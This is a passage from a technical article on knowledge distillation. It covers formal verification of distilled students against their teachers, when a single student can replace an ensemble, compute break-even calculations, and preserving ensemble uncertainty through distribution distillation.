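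Tracking the difference does not help prove plain Top-1 equivalence, and VeryDiff proved slightly fewer queries with it than without it. The margin rule explains why, because plain Top-1 equivalence includes inputs where the teacher's top two classes are almost tied, so $m$ is close to zero and no positive $e$ is small enough. A confidence threshold excludes those inputs.

### Why distilled students are a harder case

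Pruned networks suit this method unusually well because most of their weights still resemble the original's. Teuber and colleagues found that the advantage of tracking differences shrinks as the two networks' weights differ more, and when the networks have four hidden layers instead of two. The method compares networks layer by layer, so the teacher and student need the same number of layers.

A student trained from random weights rarely meets these conditions. Two networks that compute the same function can have their hidden neurons in different orders, which makes $W_t-W_f$ large. The ordinary distillation loss compares only outputs, so it doesn't line the neurons up. Differential verification is therefore better suited to a student that starts as a copy of its teacher. Stanton and colleagues also got a near-perfect match only when the student started close to the teacher's weights.

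The largest networks in the VeryDiff experiments had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. For the pruned and retrained MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 484 of 3,200 queries, refuted it in 310, and left the other three-quarters undecided. Teuber and colleagues note that no available equivalence verifier, including their own, comes with a principled argument that its results remain valid despite the rounding errors of computer arithmetic.

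### Giving both networks to a solver

Eleftheriadis and colleagues tried a method that also works for networks with different architectures. They wrote both networks as logical formulas, added the statement that their outputs differ by too much, and gave the result to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true. Any values it finds are a counterexample. If Z3 proves that none exist, the networks are equivalent in the chosen sense.

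Z3 usually found counterexamples quickly but was slow to prove that none existed. In one test, the researchers compared an MNIST network, which had a single hidden layer of ten neurons and 7,960 weights and biases, with an altered copy. With one value changed, Z3 needed 30 seconds to prove that the outputs stayed within a loose tolerance, and it could not settle Top-1 equivalence in ten minutes. With two values changed, it settled neither. Differential verification should handle this pair easily because $W_t-W_f$ is zero almost everywhere, but the formula for Z3 contains both complete networks without marking them as nearly identical.

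They also tested networks that imitate a model predictive controller for keeping a car in its lane, comparing versions saved after 30, 35 and 40 passes over the training data. Z3 took two seconds to find that the versions were not identical, but it could not determine within ten minutes whether their steering angles always agreed to within 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The networks had only six inputs, and the tolerance was almost a quarter of the full steering range.

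These experiments ran on a laptop in 2022 with a general-purpose solver, and specialised verifiers do better. The results are still a useful warning, because a control engineer would want to check students like the lane-keeping networks.

### Finding the worst disagreement with a controller

Schwan and colleagues compare a network directly with the slow controller it imitates, and they do not need the two to resemble each other internally. They describe both as constraints in a single mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Solving it gives the largest disagreement over all states:

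$$\gamma=\max_{x\in X}\;\lVert t(x)-f(x)\rVert_\infty$$

For a ReLU with input $z$ between a negative lower bound $l$ and a positive upper bound $h$, the constraints on its output $u$ are

$$u\ge 0,\quad u\ge z,\quad u\le z-l(1-\beta),\quad u\le h\beta,\quad \beta\in\{0,1\}$$

If β is 1, the constraints force $u=z$, so the neuron is on. If β is 0, they force $u=0$.

The teacher is harder to describe because its output is the solution of another optimisation problem. Schwan and colleagues replace that problem with its optimality conditions, which are equations and inequalities that only the best plan satisfies. For each limit in the problem, a binary variable indicates whether the plan reaches it. The solver can then search over all states without running the teacher at any of them.

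This works only if the teacher has an exact description of this kind. A controller with linear dynamics, linear limits and a quadratic cost has one, but the controller for Hertneck and colleagues' chemical reactor does not, because the reactor's dynamics are nonlinear. One can approximate a nonlinear teacher with linear pieces, but the proof then applies only to the approximation unless one also bounds the approximation's error.

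The test case was a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage, and one input between 0 and 1. The researchers designed a robust teacher that tolerates input errors of up to 0.1, then trained a student network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 of the teacher's answers. The student's output differed from the teacher's by at most 0.073, which is within that tolerance, so the teacher's guarantee covers the student at every state where the teacher has a plan. From those states, the student keeps the converter within its limits and brings it to a small region around its target, where a simple linear controller takes over. The guarantee holds without exception, not just with high probability, but it assumes that the converter follows its linear model.

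They also trained a student on an ordinary controller with no built-in tolerance. The student disagreed with its teacher by up to 0.24, almost a quarter of the input range, at a voltage close to the upper limit. The researchers could still prove the student stable near the target by checking directly that the teacher's cost $V$ falls at every step when the student chooses the inputs. But this check leads to a type of program that is usually harder to solve, and the region it certified was much smaller than the region where the student seemed to work.

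This second student ran on real hardware. An inexpensive microcontroller computed each decision in at most 27.5 microseconds, well within the 100 microseconds available, and the converter stayed within its limits in the start-up test. The robust student, which has the stronger guarantee, was not part of that experiment.

Solving time grows exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer, because every neuron adds a binary variable. Longer plans add limits and therefore binary variables. Unlike in Alsmeier and colleagues' method, the number of state variables does not directly affect solving time.

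Schwan and colleagues recommend deep networks, because they can represent more complicated functions with a given number of neurons, while Teuber and colleagues recommend wide ones. The advice differs because an exact solver is limited mainly by the number of neurons, whereas VeryDiff's bounds get looser with every layer.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known example of verifying a compressed model is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated a score for each piece of advice, such as "turn left", in a very large number of situations, and stored the scores in a table, which was the trusted model. Looking up an answer was fast, but the table needed gigabytes of memory, too much for some aircraft hardware.

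In 2016, Kyle Julian and collaborators trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, which cut the memory needed by a factor of about 1,000. In simulations, the networks performed much like the table. But simulations cover only the encounters someone chooses to simulate, and a network can produce strange outputs between the table's entries.

Guy Katz and collaborators then used the networks, 45 small ones with 300 ReLU neurons each, to test Reluplex, the verifier they introduced in 2017. They wrote ten properties to check, including that a network should advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved many of the properties and found counterexamples to others. This was a major advance at the time, and the networks became a standard benchmark for verifiers.

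Each property concerned a single piece of advice in a limited set of situations. Avoiding a collision takes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the whole loop by working backwards from collisions to the encounters that could lead to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the networks' advice led to a collision. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result does not show that the operational system is unsafe.

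The 2017 proofs were correct, but they covered neither whole encounters nor the distance between the networks and the table. The converter student has a guarantee for the whole loop because Schwan and colleagues had both a bound on its error at every state and a theorem that the teacher tolerates errors of that size. For ACAS Xu, a bound on the error alone would not have been enough, because a tiny error can change the advice where two options have nearly equal scores. Someone would still have to show that the aircraft stays safe after such a change.

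A student proven equivalent to its teacher can also share the teacher's faults. In their aircraft queries, Teuber and colleagues compare the ACAS networks with pruned copies. If an original network steers an aircraft into a collision, a provably close copy may well do the same.

### Students chosen because they are easy to verify

If the teacher is too large to verify, another option is to distil it into a student simple enough to verify, and prove the specification for the student alone. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents R4V, a tool that automates this. R4V removes or shrinks layers of the teacher and trains the resulting network to match the teacher's outputs.

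One test of R4V used DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. Each of ten properties required the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the recorded one when every pixel value in a test image changed by at most 2. The verifier Neurify spent more than five hours per property on the original network and could not prove or disprove any. On a student with five fewer layers, it proved all ten in about 41 minutes each.

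The researchers then looked for the best balance between similarity and ease of verification:

| Network | Neurons | Mean squared difference from teacher | Result for the ten properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82,669 | 0 | None settled |
| Two fully connected layers removed | 81,405 | 0.003 | All proved |
| Two convolutional layers removed | 77,933 | 0.005 | Six proved |
| Four convolutional layers removed | 56,621 | 0.008 | All proved |
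| Only one layer kept | 11 | 0.062 | All proved, in seconds |

Removing two fully connected layers took out only 1.5% of the neurons but made all ten properties provable, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The 11-neuron network in the last row imitates its teacher badly but still satisfies all ten properties, so satisfying them is weak evidence of good driving.

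The proofs also don't bound how far the student can differ from the teacher. R4V measures the difference as an average, and the researchers' limit of 0.01 is slightly more than the teacher's own mean squared error of 0.008 on recorded steering angles. This is reasonable if only the ten properties matter, but anything else that people trust about the teacher has to be checked again in the student.

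In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues keep the teacher's architecture and instead make the student less sensitive to changes in its input. They measure sensitivity with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. Training reduces both this bound and the student's distance from the teacher. When the two goals conflict, training normally prioritizes matching the teacher, but switches to reducing sensitivity once the match is good enough.

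In the test, a simulated car has to drive around an obstacle to a target in 40 steps, from any starting point in a small region. This specification covers the whole control loop, unlike the early ACAS Xu properties. A verifier called ReachNN calculates a region that contains every position the car could reach, and that region grows quickly when the controller is sensitive.

| Controller | Bound on Lipschitz constant | Result | Time |
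|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 244.3 | Unknown, failed at step 15 | 13 hours |
| First student | 100.0 | Unknown, failed at step 34 | 3.8 hours |
| Second student | 13.1 | Proved for all 40 steps | 1.3 hours |

One term in ReachNN's error bound is the Lipschitz constant multiplied by the spacing between sample points. Because the controller has three inputs, keeping this term equally small would take about 6,500 times as many samples for the teacher as for the second student.

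All three controllers reached the target safely in simulations, but the second student, the only one with a proof, turned more slowly and passed closer to the obstacle than the others. A developer who cares about that distance should include it in the specification. Lower sensitivity was also not enough for every verifier. Verisig failed to finish a proof even for a student with a bound of 17.1.

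Decision trees are easier still to verify, because a tree is a series of simple tests on the inputs that ends in a fixed action. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which distils a trained network into a tree. It builds on DAgger but gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have worse consequences. For a toy version of the video game Pong, they proved that the resulting tree never loses. As Fan and colleagues note, such trees suit only controllers that choose from a fixed set of actions, which rules out continuous steering.

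## When one network can replace an ensemble

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times as much computation per answer as one of them. A single student network of the same size would avoid that extra computation, but whether it can match the ensemble's accuracy depends on why the ensemble is more accurate than its individual members.

### Where the gain comes from

Suppose three classifiers are each right on 80% of images and make their errors independently. A majority vote fails only when at least two of them are wrong, so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. If the three always failed on the same images, voting would leave the error rate at 20%.

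Real networks fall in between. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seeds. The networks classified 71.66% of test images correctly on average, and averaging their outputs raised this to 76.85%. If their errors had been independent, a vote among eleven such networks would have reached at least 94%.

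Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, predict the gain from the disagreement-error ratio (DER):

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[D(h,h')]}{\mathbb{E}[L(h)]}$$

Here $D(h,h')$ is the share of inputs on which two randomly chosen members give different answers, and $L(h)$ is one member's error rate. The gain itself is the ensemble improvement rate (EIR), the share of the average member's errors that a majority vote removes. With $K$ classes,

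$$\frac{2(K-1)\,\mathrm{DER}-(3K-4)}{K}\;\le\;\mathrm{EIR}\;\le\;\mathrm{DER}$$

The upper limit holds because a vote can correct a member's error only where that member disagrees with the vote, and a random member disagrees with the vote no more often than with another random member. Suppose members are wrong on 10% of inputs. If two of them disagree on 5% of inputs, the ratio of disagreement to error is 0.5, and the vote can remove at most half the errors. If they disagree on 16%, the ratio is 1.6, and with ten classes the vote removes at least 28% of the errors.

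Disagreement alone would be a poor guide. Even members that disagree on 20% of inputs have a disagreement-to-error ratio of only 0.5, again, if they are wrong on 40%.

The lower limit depends on a condition that Theisen and colleagues call competence. Roughly, the right answer must win close votes at least as often as it loses them. Without competence, voting can increase the error. If 49% of the members are always right and 51% are always wrong, the average error is 51%, but the majority vote is wrong every time. Theisen and colleagues prove that a competent ensemble is never worse than its average member, and they found that competence holds broadly in practice.

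They also found that voting helps much less once each member is large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Among ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the ratio fell below 1 only for networks this large. It was also below 1 for 25 BERT language models they fine-tuned on seven small language tasks. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, still gain a lot from voting because each tree stops growing as soon as it fits its training data.

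A smaller gain may still be worth having. Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 networks fit their training data almost perfectly, and averaging ten of them removed 18% of the errors.

A developer can estimate the gain before training all ten. In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Hodgkinson and colleagues show that the average disagreement among $N$ members, counting each member's zero disagreement with itself, is about $1-1/N$ of its value in an infinitely large ensemble. That is about two-thirds for three members and nine-tenths for ten. They used three networks to accurately predict the error rates of larger ensembles for several architectures and image datasets. The prediction also uses a constant of 4/3, which fits nearly all the networks they tested, though they have not proved it.

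### Early evidence that one network is enough

In 2006, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil compressed an ensemble by training a small model to minimise the squared difference between its logits and the ensemble's.

Hinton and colleagues showed that this is a special case of their own method. Let $z_i$ be the student's logits, $v_i$ the teacher's, and $q_i$ and $p_i$ the corresponding probabilities at temperature $T$. If $T$ is large compared with the logits and each set of logits averages zero, the gradient of the distillation loss $C$ is

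$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}=\frac{1}{T}(q_i-p_i)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{KT^2}(z_i-v_i)$$

which is the gradient of a squared difference, up to a constant. At lower temperatures, very negative logits have much less influence. That can be an advantage, because ordinary training hardly constrains those logits and they may be mostly noise.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested ensemble distillation mainly on speech recognition. The researchers trained ten copies of a slightly outdated version of the network behind Android's voice search, which had about 85 million parameters. Each copy started from different random weights and was trained on about 2,000 hours of spoken English to assign short slices of audio, called frames, to one of 14,000 sound categories.

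| System | Frames classified correctly | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Distilled student | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The student kept 86% of the ensemble's gain in frame accuracy and all of its small reduction in word errors, using a tenth of the computation per query.

### Why ordinary training misses what the ensemble knows

This success is puzzling. The student has the same architecture as each ensemble member, so a single network evidently has enough capacity to represent what the ensemble has learned. The student can also learn this from the same training images. Yet the individual members did not learn all of it through ordinary training on those images, even though each classified them almost perfectly.

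Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that many classes have several identifying features, which they call views. A person can recognise a car by its headlights, its wheels or its windows. Most photographs show several of these, but from some angles only one is visible.

The simplest example has two classes with two features each. Headlights and wheels might identify cars, while eyes and ears identify cats. In each class, 80% of the images show both features, 10% show only the first, and 10% show only the second. Every image also contains a trace of one feature of the other class, a tenth as strong. For instance, a headlight may look a little like a cat's eye.

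When a network trains on this data, its random starting weights favour one feature of each class, and it learns that feature first. If it learns headlights, it soon correctly classifies the 90% of car images that show them. Once it is confident about those images, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The other 10% are too few for it to learn about wheels, so it memorises them from incidental noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones.

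Another network may learn wheels instead. If each network is equally likely to learn either feature, the chance that ten networks all learn the same one for cars is 1 in 512, so the ensemble almost certainly covers both.

A student can learn the features it would otherwise miss from the ensemble's soft outputs. Suppose a car image has headlights that look faintly like a cat's eyes. The ensemble scores "car" and "cat" in the proportion 2 to 0.1, while a network that recognises cats only by their ears scores them 2 to 0. Both networks classify the image as a car, so the true label cannot correct the second one. To match the 0.1, a student has to respond to eyes as well as ears. These faint traces also appear in ordinary images, so the student sees the missing feature far more often than it would if it could learn only from the rare images that show nothing else.

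Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version for many classes. Let μ be the share of images that show only one of their class's two features clearly. With high probability:

- A single network has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ.
- An ensemble of a modest number of networks has a test error of at most 0.001μ.
- A student of the ensemble also has a test error of at most 0.001μ.
- A network that learns from just one other network of the same kind, which is called self-distillation, has a test error of at most 0.26μ.

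If μ were 20%, as in the example, the error would be about 10% for a single network, at most 0.02% for both the ensemble and its student, and at most 5.2% for a self-distilled network. Self-distillation roughly halves the error because the student learns the teacher's features in addition to its own.

The proof assumes that each input consists of many patches, a few of which contain features while the rest are mostly noise. Each class has two features, all features are orthogonal, and the labels contain no errors. The learner is a two-layer convolutional network with a smoothed ReLU, and the proof requires a large number of classes. The self-distillation result also assumes that the two features of a class are about equally strong. Unlike standard distillation, the distillation step corrects the student only where its probability for a class is lower than the teacher's.

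### How well the theory fits real networks

Allen-Zhu and Li also ran the comparison on real images from CIFAR-100, and the table gives the test accuracy. For the fourth column, they trained the sum of several networks as one large network instead of training each separately. The sum had ten networks in the first two rows and four in the third, because memory ran out.

| Architecture | One network | Ensemble of ten | Sum, trained as one | Student of the ensemble | Self-distilled |
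|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 68.88% | 73.74% | 73.14% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 73.18% | 79.03% | 78.12% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 81.83% | 83.81% | 83.56% |

Training the sum of the members as one network gave little or no improvement over a single member, and in two cases lowered accuracy. The ensemble's advantage therefore comes from training the members separately, not from its size. This fits the theory, because once the sum classifies an image correctly, no member receives much gradient from that image.

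The student falls further short of the ensemble than the theorem suggests. It kept 40% of the ensemble's gain with ResNet-34, 56% with ResNet-28-2 and 72% with the much wider ResNet-28-10. Some shortfall is expected, because distilled students usually don't match their teachers exactly.

Self-distillation from one network achieved 66% to 89% of the improvement from distilling an ensemble of ten. A developer with only one trained network has good reason to try it before training nine more.

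Another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li supports the idea of multiple views. They split the channels of an intermediate layer in a trained network into eight groups and trained new networks on one group each. With one architecture, the accuracy of single networks fell from 79.10% to 76.88%, but that of their ensemble fell only from 82.64% to 82.24%. For many images, several separate parts of the representation apparently each contain enough information to classify the image.

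They also distilled the ensemble ten times from different random starts and averaged the ten students. With ResNet-28-2, averaging added only 1.4 points to the students' accuracy, compared with 4.75 points for the original networks. The students were more alike than the original networks, as one would expect if each student had learned most of the features.

### When averaging or distilling does not help

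The theory predicts no gain from an ensemble when the data lacks multiple views. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with synthetic inputs, which have no separate parts like headlights and wheels. They drew the inputs from a normal distribution or a mixture of several, and labelled them with a linear function or a fixed neural network. Across many combinations of input, labelling function and learner, the ensemble did no better than one network. In one typical case, single networks scored 80.3% and the ensemble 79.6%.

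This result also counts against the common explanation that averaging works by smoothing out lucky and unlucky training runs. Only the CIFAR-100 ensembles improved, even though accuracy varied less between runs on CIFAR-100 (0.1 to 0.4 points) than on the synthetic data (about 0.5 to 1 points).

Averaging also doesn't help if training always reaches the same solution. Some simpler methods have a single best solution and reach it from any starting point, so every member of the ensemble would be identical.

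In other cases the ensemble helps but distillation fails. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models that combine a fixed set of random features and cannot learn new ones. For one such model on CIFAR-10, an ensemble raised accuracy from 69.15% to 73.29%, but a distilled student reached only 68.82%. The ensemble's advantage came from features that the student lacked and could not learn. Training the sum of the ensemble's models as a single model worked best, at 74.71%.

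### Teachers that copy wrong labels

Ensembles can also correct errors in the training labels. Suppose annotators have labelled 20% of cats as dogs. A large network that fits these labels perfectly will also label up to about 20% of new cats as dogs. *Knowledge Distillation* (Kaplun, Malach and colleagues, 2022) calls such a network a sampler because its answers resemble random draws from the noisy labels.

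A student trained on the votes of many samplers can classify more accurately than any one of them. If eleven samplers each independently have a 20% chance of mislabelling a given cat, a majority of them is wrong about 1.2% of the time. Kaplun and colleagues prove that a student trained on such votes can come as close as desired to the best possible classifier, given enough samplers and enough unlabelled inputs. The number of samplers needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, where γ is the smallest gap between the probability of the right label and that of a wrong one. With two classes and 20% noise, γ is 0.6.

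They also prove that each input needs a label from only one teacher, picked at random, which takes one pass instead of ten. The labels are then noisier, so the student needs roughly $1/\gamma^2$ times as much unlabelled data to average out the noise.

To test this, the researchers trained ResNet-18 teachers on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, then trained students on about five million similar images that the teachers had labelled.

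| Classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One teacher | 81.3% |
| Ensemble of ten teachers | 87.8% |
| Student of one teacher | 86.8% |
| Student of ten teachers, one chosen at random per image | 90.0% |
| Student of ten teachers, voting on each image | 90.2% |

Both students trained by ten teachers were more accurate than the teachers' ensemble. A student can average out errors both across the teachers' votes and across many similar images, and here it had five million images to learn from. Using one randomly chosen teacher for each image, instead of a full vote, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

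The theorems assume that each teacher trains on its own independent sample and that the student's class of models contains the best classifier. In their experiments, Kaplun and colleagues got better results when the teachers' training data overlapped. A more serious limit is that the right label must be more common than any wrong one for each kind of input. If annotators label most cats of some breed as dogs, the teachers will mostly do the same, and neither voting nor distillation can correct the error.

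### Voting on each step of a chain of thought

A language model that reasons at length can fail at any of thousands of steps. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, November 2026) analyses an ensemble for this problem. The learner sees $n$ worked examples, each a prompt followed by a chain of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words). It must then produce the whole correct chain for each new prompt, and a single wrong token counts as failure.

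The method is bagging, a technique from the 1990s that trains each member on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. The members vote on every token, and the winning token becomes part of the text from which they predict the next. The number of members is

$$N=\max\{4,\lceil\log_2(2T/\delta)\rceil\}$$

where δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. For chains of 10,000 tokens and δ = 1%, that is 21 members. A hundred times longer chains need only 28.

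With high probability, the ensemble's error rate is at most a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$, where $d$ measures how complex the class of models is. This bound does not depend on the chain length $T$. The error of a single model that fits all the examples can grow with $\log T$, because that model has to be right at every step. The ensemble only needs most members to be right at each step, and different members may fail at different steps.

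To distil the ensemble, Altabaa and colleagues have it write chains for new, unlabelled prompts, then choose the single model in the class that reproduces the most chains exactly. With at least $n\log(nT)$ such prompts, the bound on this model's error rate is the same as the ensemble's, up to a constant factor. For $n = 100{,}000$ worked examples and chains of $T = 10{,}000$ tokens, this is about 2.1 million prompts. Longer chains require the ensemble to run more members on every query, whereas distillation needs extra prompts only once, for training.

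A student that matches the ensemble "up to a constant factor" can still be substantially less accurate. If the ensemble's error is at most $\hat\varepsilon$, the student's error is bounded by $5\hat\varepsilon$ plus a term that shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If the ensemble fails on 0.1% of prompts, the bound allows the student to fail on more than 0.5%. The constant in the ensemble's own bound is at least 87,000, so that bound is uninformative unless the worked examples outnumber $d$ by at least that factor. The theorem describes how errors scale and doesn't predict the error rate of a particular model.

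It also assumes that some model in the class reproduces every example exactly, and that training finds the best student. Gradient descent does not guarantee finding the best student, and the image classifiers failed to match their teachers even on the training set. Altabaa and colleagues show that distillation can keep the ensemble's advantage on long chains, but experiments are needed to test whether it does so in real language models.

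### Ensembles when text is scarce

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) provide experimental evidence from language models, though not for long reasoning. They asked how best to train with plentiful compute but little text, and limited most of their models to 200 million tokens of web text.

They first improved the single models. Standard training overfitted as the models grew, and fixing this took up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They then trained eight models of 300 million parameters each and averaged their logits. To train the student, a new 300-million-parameter model, they sampled text from the ensemble without a prompt and mixed it with the real text.

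| Model | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Best single model, 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Ensemble of eight | 3.32 |
| Student of the ensemble, 300 million parameters | 3.36 |
| Estimated limit for ever larger single models | 3.43 |

The student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the parameters. It also beat the researchers' estimated limit for a single model of any size trained on the same text without a teacher.

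Self-distillation again accounted for much of the improvement. A student distilled from a single 300-million-parameter model roughly matched the 3.43 limit, which is about two-thirds of the way from the best single model to the ensemble's student. The training mixture had to include real text, because training only on a model's own output can make the next model worse.

The researchers saw similar gains from ensembles with up to 1.6 billion training tokens, still far fewer than commercial models use. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.58% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.82% for a single model and 39.23% for a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They did not report distilling that ensemble, so the 83% figure comes only from the small models.

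### When the student pays for itself

Distillation takes computation up front and saves it on every later query. Suppose a developer distills an ensemble of ten networks into a student the size of one member. Labelling one million inputs with the ensemble takes ten million forward passes (runs of one network on one input). Each training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes per example, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice as long as computing the output. Ten epochs (passes over the data) therefore take the equivalent of 30 million forward passes, for a total of 40 million.

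Each query then needs one pass instead of ten. The student has paid for itself after 40 million divided by nine, or about 4.4 million queries. A service with a million queries a day gets there in less than five days. In general, with $M$ members, $D$ inputs and $E$ epochs, the break-even point is

$$Q=\frac{D\,(M+3E)}{M-1}$$

The result depends on how the developer trains the student:

| Version of the example | Up-front cost, million passes | Break-even, million queries |
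|---|---|---|
| Ten members, as above | 40 | 4.4 |
| One random member labels each input | 31 | 3.4 |
| Five members instead of ten | 35 | 8.8 |
| New random crops in every epoch, with new labels | 130 | 14.4 |
| Attacks on the student during training | 280 | 31 |

The last row assumes that a training step with ten-step attacks takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Even then, a busy service saves enough compute to make up for the training in about a month. A model that answers a few thousand specialist queries a year never will, so its operator might as well run the ensemble.

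Long chains of thought increase the compute involved but don't change the conclusion. In the example with 21 members, 10,000 tokens per chain and 2.1 million prompts, generating the chains and training the student on them once takes about 500 billion single-token passes. Using the student instead of the ensemble saves 20 passes per token, or 200,000 per answer, so the savings equal the initial compute after about 2.5 million answers.

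These figures leave out the computation needed to train the members, which is required whether or not a student replaces them. Training an ensemble can take too long to be practical. Hinton and colleagues had an image classifier at Google that had already trained for about six months on many machines, and an ensemble of such networks would have taken years. They instead trained one general network and many small specialists for groups of classes that it often confused. The figures also cover only computation, but an operator who replaces the ensemble loses its members' disagreement and any certificate that depends on their votes.

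An alternative to an ensemble is to spend the same effort on one larger model. A single network with ten times the parameters takes about as much compute per query as ten small ones, so it also needs distilling before it can run quickly. The supply of data largely determines which makes the better teacher. On CIFAR-100, one ResNet-28-10 scored 81.51%, slightly more than the 81.13% scored by an ensemble of ten ResNet-28-2 networks. But the ResNet-28-10 is five times as wide as each small network and has roughly 25 times as many weights, so the ensemble did nearly as well with less than half the total weights.

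When text is scarce, an ensemble clearly achieves a lower loss than a single model of the same total size. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their single models, and it predicts a loss of about 3.45 for one model with 2.4 billion parameters, as many as the ensemble's eight members have together. The ensemble reached 3.32, and a student distilled from it reached 3.36 with an eighth of the parameters. These experiments held the amount of text fixed, so they do not test whether eight models would still be the better use of computation for a developer who has plenty of unused data and could train one model on more of it.

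## When the ensemble should be kept

A student that matches an ensemble's accuracy can still be a poor replacement for it. Comparing the outputs of the ensemble's members shows where they disagree, and voting overrides the mistakes of single members. In some designs, the ensemble also has a certificate that depends on the vote.

### Disagreement between members

Suppose one ensemble member gives a 100% probability that a picture shows a cat, and another gives a 100% probability that it shows a dog. For a second picture, both members give each animal a probability of 50%. The average is 50% for each animal in both cases, so a student trained on the averages is trained to give the same output for both pictures.

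If both members of the ensemble are undecided, the picture is probably ambiguous, and more training data would not help. If they confidently give opposite answers, at least one has learned something wrong about pictures of this kind, often because its training data included few of them. In that case, it makes sense to refer the picture to a person or a slower model.

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, separate the two cases using entropy $H$, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. For $M$ members with predictions $p_m$ and average $\bar p$,

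$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{data uncertainty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big(H[\bar p]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]\Big)}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

The total uncertainty is 1 bit for both pictures. It is all model uncertainty when the ensemble members contradict each other and all data uncertainty when both are undecided. A student that outputs only $\bar p$ gives only the total.

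Ensemble distribution distillation trains the student to reproduce the spread of the members' predictions as well as their average. The student outputs one positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class $c$, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible predictions. The average prediction for class $c$ is $\alpha_c$ divided by the sum of all the α's, and a larger sum means closer agreement among the members. With two classes, values of 50 and 50 describe members that all predict roughly 50% for each class. Values of 0.1 and 0.1 give the same average but describe members that put nearly all the probability on opposite classes. Training adjusts the α's to make the members' actual predictions as likely as possible.

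Malinin and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of several image collections and tested whether uncertainty could identify unfamiliar images. The table gives the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. The ensemble and the distribution students use model uncertainty, and the other two use total uncertainty because it is the only measure available for them. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

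| Familiar / unfamiliar | One network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Student of the distribution | Same, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 91.3% | 94.4% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 75.6% | 88.4% | 73.8% | 83.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-100 / TinyImageNet | 70.5% | 81.7% | 68.5% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| TinyImageNet / CIFAR-100 | 71.7% | 78.8% | 73.1% | 76.7% | 75.3% |

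In the first three rows, the student of the average was worse at this than a single network trained without a teacher, although it kept most of the ensemble's accuracy. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 6.7%, compared with 8.0% for a single network and 6.2% for the ensemble. The student of the distribution recovered about two-thirds of the ensemble's advantage in the second row, but it was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the student of the average, with an error rate of 7.3%.

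### Away from the training data

An ensemble's members disagree most on inputs unlike their training data, and the student is normally not trained on such inputs. Malinin and colleagues showed this with a toy problem in which points on a plane form three spirals. The student reproduced the ensemble's uncertainty near the spirals, but in some places far from them its model uncertainty was low where the ensemble's was high. Adding a ring of distant points, labelled by the ensemble, to the student's training data fixed this.

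The last column of the table shows the same remedy applied to images, using extra pictures from another collection. It helped in three of the four rows. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues, 2020) also trains the student on the ensemble's outputs for inputs outside the original range. In its toy example, the ensemble trained on inputs between −3 and 3, and the student trained on the ensemble's outputs for inputs between −5 and 5. This requires no true labels, but a developer has to guess in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

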